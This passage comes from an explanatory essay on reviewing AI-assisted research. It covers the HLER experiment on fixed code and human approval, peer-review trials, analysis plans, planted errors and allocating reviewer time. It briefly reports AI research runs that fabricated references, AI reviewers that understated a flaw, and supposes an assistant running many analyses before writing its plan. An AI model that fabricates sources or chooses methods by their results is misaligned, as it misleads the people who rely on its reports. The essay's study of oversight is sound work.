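The constraints reduced some problems more than others. Invented references and other fabrications were the main fault in 21 unconstrained runs and three constrained ones. Weak identification was the main fault in 15 unconstrained runs and five constrained ones, and data processing in one of each. By this count the AI-written code did as well as the fixed code, though Zhu and colleagues take the result as confirmation that fixed code is reliable.

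In one constrained run, the system studied whether a health insurance scheme in rural China had reduced inflammation, using city residents for comparison. This comparison is valid only if the two groups had followed similar trends before the scheme began, and a test in the fixed code showed that they had not. The AI reviewers understated the problem at first, but after several rounds they called it a serious defect. The person in charge refused to approve the paper.

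Zhu and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment to separate the effect of the fixed code from that of human approval. It used two of the four datasets from the main experiment, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Failed runs | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| AI-written code | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Overall, 11 of 40 runs failed with fixed code and 23 of 40 with AI-written code, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. With human approval, 13 of 40 runs failed, compared with 21 of 40 without it. That difference could be due to chance, even though the scoring favoured human approval. Removing both fixed code and human approval added ten failures, compared with eight when the effects of removing each alone are summed. Zhu and colleagues see this as a possible sign that the two features reinforce each other, but it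 rests on a difference of only two runs.

At the hospital network, the best time to raise the shared supplier would be when the method is being approved, because nobody would have a result to defend yet. The written method would have to state how outages at different hospitals are related, and the fixed code should not run without that statement. Otherwise, a standard routine that simulates each hospital's outages separately would repeat the error in every report.

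### Training, checklists and statistical reviewers

Medical journals have tested several ways to improve review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of randomised trials published up to 2015. The table gives the effects in standard deviations (SD).

| Change to the review | What the trials measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
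| Training or feedback for reviewers | Ratings of the reviews | No clear effect |
| Suggesting a checklist to reviewers | Quality of the revised paper | No clear effect (0.19 SD) |
| Adding a statistical reviewer | Quality of the revised paper | Better by 0.58 SD |
| Revealing reviewers' names | Ratings of the reviews | Better by 0.14 SD |
| Hiding authors' names | Ratings of the reviews | No clear effect |

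A later Cochrane review of ten trials also found that training had little or no effect on ratings of reviews, though most of the evidence was of low certainty. Of the ten, only the *BMJ* trial described earlier counted the errors reviewers found, and trained reviewers found slightly more.

The result for statistical reviewers comes from two trials by one team at one Spanish journal, *Medicina Clínica*. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports the larger trial, which analysed 115 papers. Two clinical specialists reviewed every paper, and a randomly chosen half also went to a statistical reviewer. Two evaluators then scored the original and revised versions on 36 features, for a total between 36 and 180. Scores rose by about five points for papers without a statistical reviewer and by nine to 11 for those with one.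 The description of quantitative methods improved most.

But the scale measures how well a paper reports a study, so a clear description of an unsuitable method can still score well. The statistical reviewer was also a third reviewer, and Cobo and colleagues acknowledge that the gain could come from having another reader as well as from statistical expertise. The trial is still a good reason to pair a domain-adjacent reviewer with a specialist, and the evidence for doing so is better than the evidence for sending that reviewer on a short course.

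Checklists may work better when reviewers must answer every question. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 people who had never reviewed a clinical trial report. After brief online training, each person used a tool with detailed questions about nine aspects of one report, such as how the researchers had assigned patients to groups. Experts had judged the same aspects.

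| | New reviewers with the tool | Journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate aspects flagged | 352 of 421 (84%) | 80 of 421 (19%) |
| Adequate aspects flagged | 241 of 650 (37%) | 131 of 650 (20%) |

The usual reviewers flagged adequate aspects as often as inadequate ones, so their objections did not help to tell the two apart. The comparison was unfair to them, because nobody had asked them to check these nine aspects and they had the rest of the paper to assess. The study also tested whether reviewers notice missing information, which is easier than recognising a wrong method. But an unstated assumption is missing information too. A tool that included the question "Does the report say whether these events can have a common cause?" would flag the hospital summary, and a reviewer could answer that question without any statistics.

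Reminders to reviewers have much weaker effects. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials in which journals emailed reviewers a list of ten items to check. Among 243 published trial reports, authors reported 69% of the items adequately when reviewers got the email and 67% when they did not. Among 178 published trial plans, the figure was 46% in both groups. Giving authors writing templates may not help either, judging by a trial in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2025).

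### Agreeing the method before seeing the result

Researchers in many fields register an analysis plan before they see their data, so that they cannot choose a method because of the result it gives. AI research assistants make that choice more tempting because they can try a hundred methods with little effort. The agents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues reached opposite conclusions even when they were told which effect to estimate, so a plan has to specify the method as well as the question.

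HLER enforces this order by having a person approve the method before seeing the final estimates. Its experiment did not test whether the timing matters, because the runs without early approval had no human approval at all. There is still reason to expect a benefit, because a reviewer who sees only the plan cannot be influenced by a welcome result, the way reviewers were in the experiment by Emerson and colleagues.

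Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to treating a registered plan as a sign of quality. An analysis that was changed after seeing the data can still be valid if the stated uncertainty accounts for the choices made along the way. Strict rules can also discourage useful exploration. In the hospital case, for example, a plan that specified independent outages would be wrong from the start, and adding the supplier later would improve the analysis.

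A plan is also useless if nobody reads it. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, only 14% of which had a review that mentioned opening the registered plan. The assistant could attach to its risk analysis a list of every departure from the plan, with the reason for each and the results under both the planned and the changed method. The reviewer should check the plan's date against the saved logs, because an assistant could run many analyses before writing the plan.

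### Keeping records and separating the checker from the builder

A complete research record includes the prompts, the random seeds and the discarded runs as well as the final code, data and logs. The strongest evidence for keeping one is the DiscoveryAgent experiment, in which reviewers with a record and an audit agent found far more planted errors than those with neither. Saving everything takes little effort, but the record has to be easy to search. Linking every number in the report to the run that produced it should help.

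Banks separate the people who build a model from those who validate it. In guidance issued in 2011, US regulators asked for validators with the expertise to challenge a model and enough influence to get it changed. The validators examine the model's theory and assumptions, compare its results with those of other models, and check its predictions against what happened.

For the hospital network, this would mean that whoever asked the assistant for the report could not also approve it. The trial by Cobo and colleagues gives some indirect support, since an outside statistician improved papers that two other people were already reviewing. But independent reviewers can still focus on the wrong things. The outside experts who reviewed the sulphur dioxide plant paid little attention to the assumption that mattered most. A second AI agent running on the same model is a poor substitute for an independent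 validator because it may make the same mistakes as the first.

### Planting errors in routine work

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers find errors by planting some in the reports they check. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. Suppose the hospital network plants 20 errors in a year and its reviewers find eight. The detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. If the reviewers also found 12 real errors, there were probably about 12 / 0.4 = 30 real errors, of which they missed about 18. The confidence interval gives a range of seven to 51 missed errors.

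This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the organisation plants only slips, it will overestimate how well its reviewers detect method errors. It should therefore also plant some omissions, such as a simulation that leaves out the shared supplier, and give reviewers the documents they need to find them.

A planted error could reach the finance committee, so someone outside the review should keep the correct version and a list of the changes, and withdraw the altered copy as soon as the review is over. Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, but not where. That knowledge may not distort the results much, since knowing about the study made little difference in the experiment by Godlee et al.

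### Having the responsible person explain the method

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to explain their papers on video. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a listed author gives a talk of 20 to 30 minutes and must be visible. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

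For its 2027 meeting, STOC also publishes all submissions with the authors' names and limits each author to five. The committee had thought 1,200 to 1,600 submissions likely, or perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the rules, STOC lists 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. The committee calls the rules experiments, and STOC won't notify authors of its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to know whether the videos help reviewers recognise papers that their authors don't understand.

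The speaker in a recorded talk can read out a script written by an AI model. Live questions are harder to prepare for, especially if they ask for a prediction. The reviewer of the hospital report could ask how the 0.26% would change if one supplier failure stopped all 20 hospitals in 2% of years. Someone who can only repeat the summary will probably struggle, but anyone who understands the model will see that the answer must be at least 2%. The assistant can confirm this with a new run.

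### Ten hours for one report

Reviewers should spend most of their time on assumptions that could change the result a lot and may well be wrong. In the hospital case, the reviewer could use the first hour to recompute the 0.26% and ask the assistant for a few runs that each change one assumption. One of these runs should include a common cause, even though the summary doesn't include one.

The reviewer can then estimate the value of each further hour. Let w be the chance that an assumption is wrong, and d the number of percentage points by which the risk would change if it were. If an hour of checking has a 40% chance of exposing a wrong assumption, and each later hour has the same chance of exposing one that is still hidden, the value of hour k is

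w × d × 0.4 × 0.6^(k−1).

The chances in the table are guesses, and the risks come from rerunning the hospital model. The reviewer gives the first assumption a higher chance of being wrong because the summary doesn't mention it.

| Assumption | Chance it is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Value of each successive hour | Hours to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages have no common cause | 50% | 2.0% | 0.35, 0.21, 0.13, 0.08, 0.05 | 4 |
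| The fund covers four outages (it may cover only three) | 25% | 1.6% | 0.13, 0.08, 0.05 | 2 |
| Each hospital's yearly chance is 5% (it may be 7%) | 25% | 1.1% | 0.08, 0.05 | 1 |

The reviewer has seven hours to divide among three tasks, and choosing the most valuable hours gives them four, two and one. More simulated years would move the result by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so an hour on them is worth about 0.01 at most. Half an hour is enough to check a new seed and match the summary to the log of the final run. The reviewer uses the last hour and a half to write up the objections and check the assistant's corrections.

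The reviewer would need very little mathematics for the four hours on common causes. They would read the software contracts, check the incident records for days when several hospitals went down together, and ask the IT department what else the hospitals share. If the committee accepts exhausting the fund in at most 1% of years, the limit would be broken if the supplier failed in about 0.9% of years, or about once in 110 years. The IT department can judge whether failures that frequent are plausible.

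The hours depend on the guesses, and the measure treats every percentage point as equally important. If a small change would push the risk over the committee's limit, the assumption behind that change deserves more time than the table shows.

Zhu and colleagues give a formula for a related choice, how to divide a person's attention between one approval point and general oversight of the work. The share for the approval point is

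λ = (1/A) × ln(χnA/Z),

where n is the number of candidate outputs the AI produces, A and Z are how much good the person's effort does at the approval point and in general oversight, and χ is larger when the candidates are more alike in quality. If the formula gives zero or less, the approval point is not worth having. The formula implies that the approval point needs more attention when the assistant generates more candidates. The experiment did not measure A or Z, so the formula cannot tell a manager how many hours to assign.

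### Costs, false alarms and fatigue

People's time is the main expense. An HLER run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost $0.80 to $1.50 in AI model fees. Ten hours of review would cost $1,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, and reviewing 100 reports a year this way would take more than half of one person's working time. By comparison, reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent a little under two hours on a paper. An organisation could reserve the full ten hours for reports that affect large sums or people's safety, and give the others only the first hour, including the run with a common cause.

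More thorough checking usually brings more false alarms. The new reviewers in the study by Chauvin and colleagues raised about three correct objections and two false ones per paper, compared with 0.7 and 1.1 for the journals' reviewers. If each objection took 15 minutes to answer, the two false ones would take half an hour, which is worthwhile if the correct ones include a serious error. But analysts who receive many false objections may start to dismiss correct ones too. Reviewers of risk analyses can reduce this danger by asking for a new run before they object and by leaving out anything that hardly changes the result.

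Tired reviewers also miss more. If they follow the advice to stop after about two hours, a ten-hour review needs at least five sessions. Hullman describes a possible "review death spiral", in which overloaded reviewers become less reliable and authors respond by submitting more poor work. AI tools that flag problems for people to judge may not prevent this, because people who lack the time or expertise to check the flags rely on them too much.

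Approval points can also tire the people who give approval. Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent on each approval, or whether different people would have made the same decision. An organisation that adopts approval points could record both, and occasionally submit a method with a known flaw to see whether the approver still notices it.
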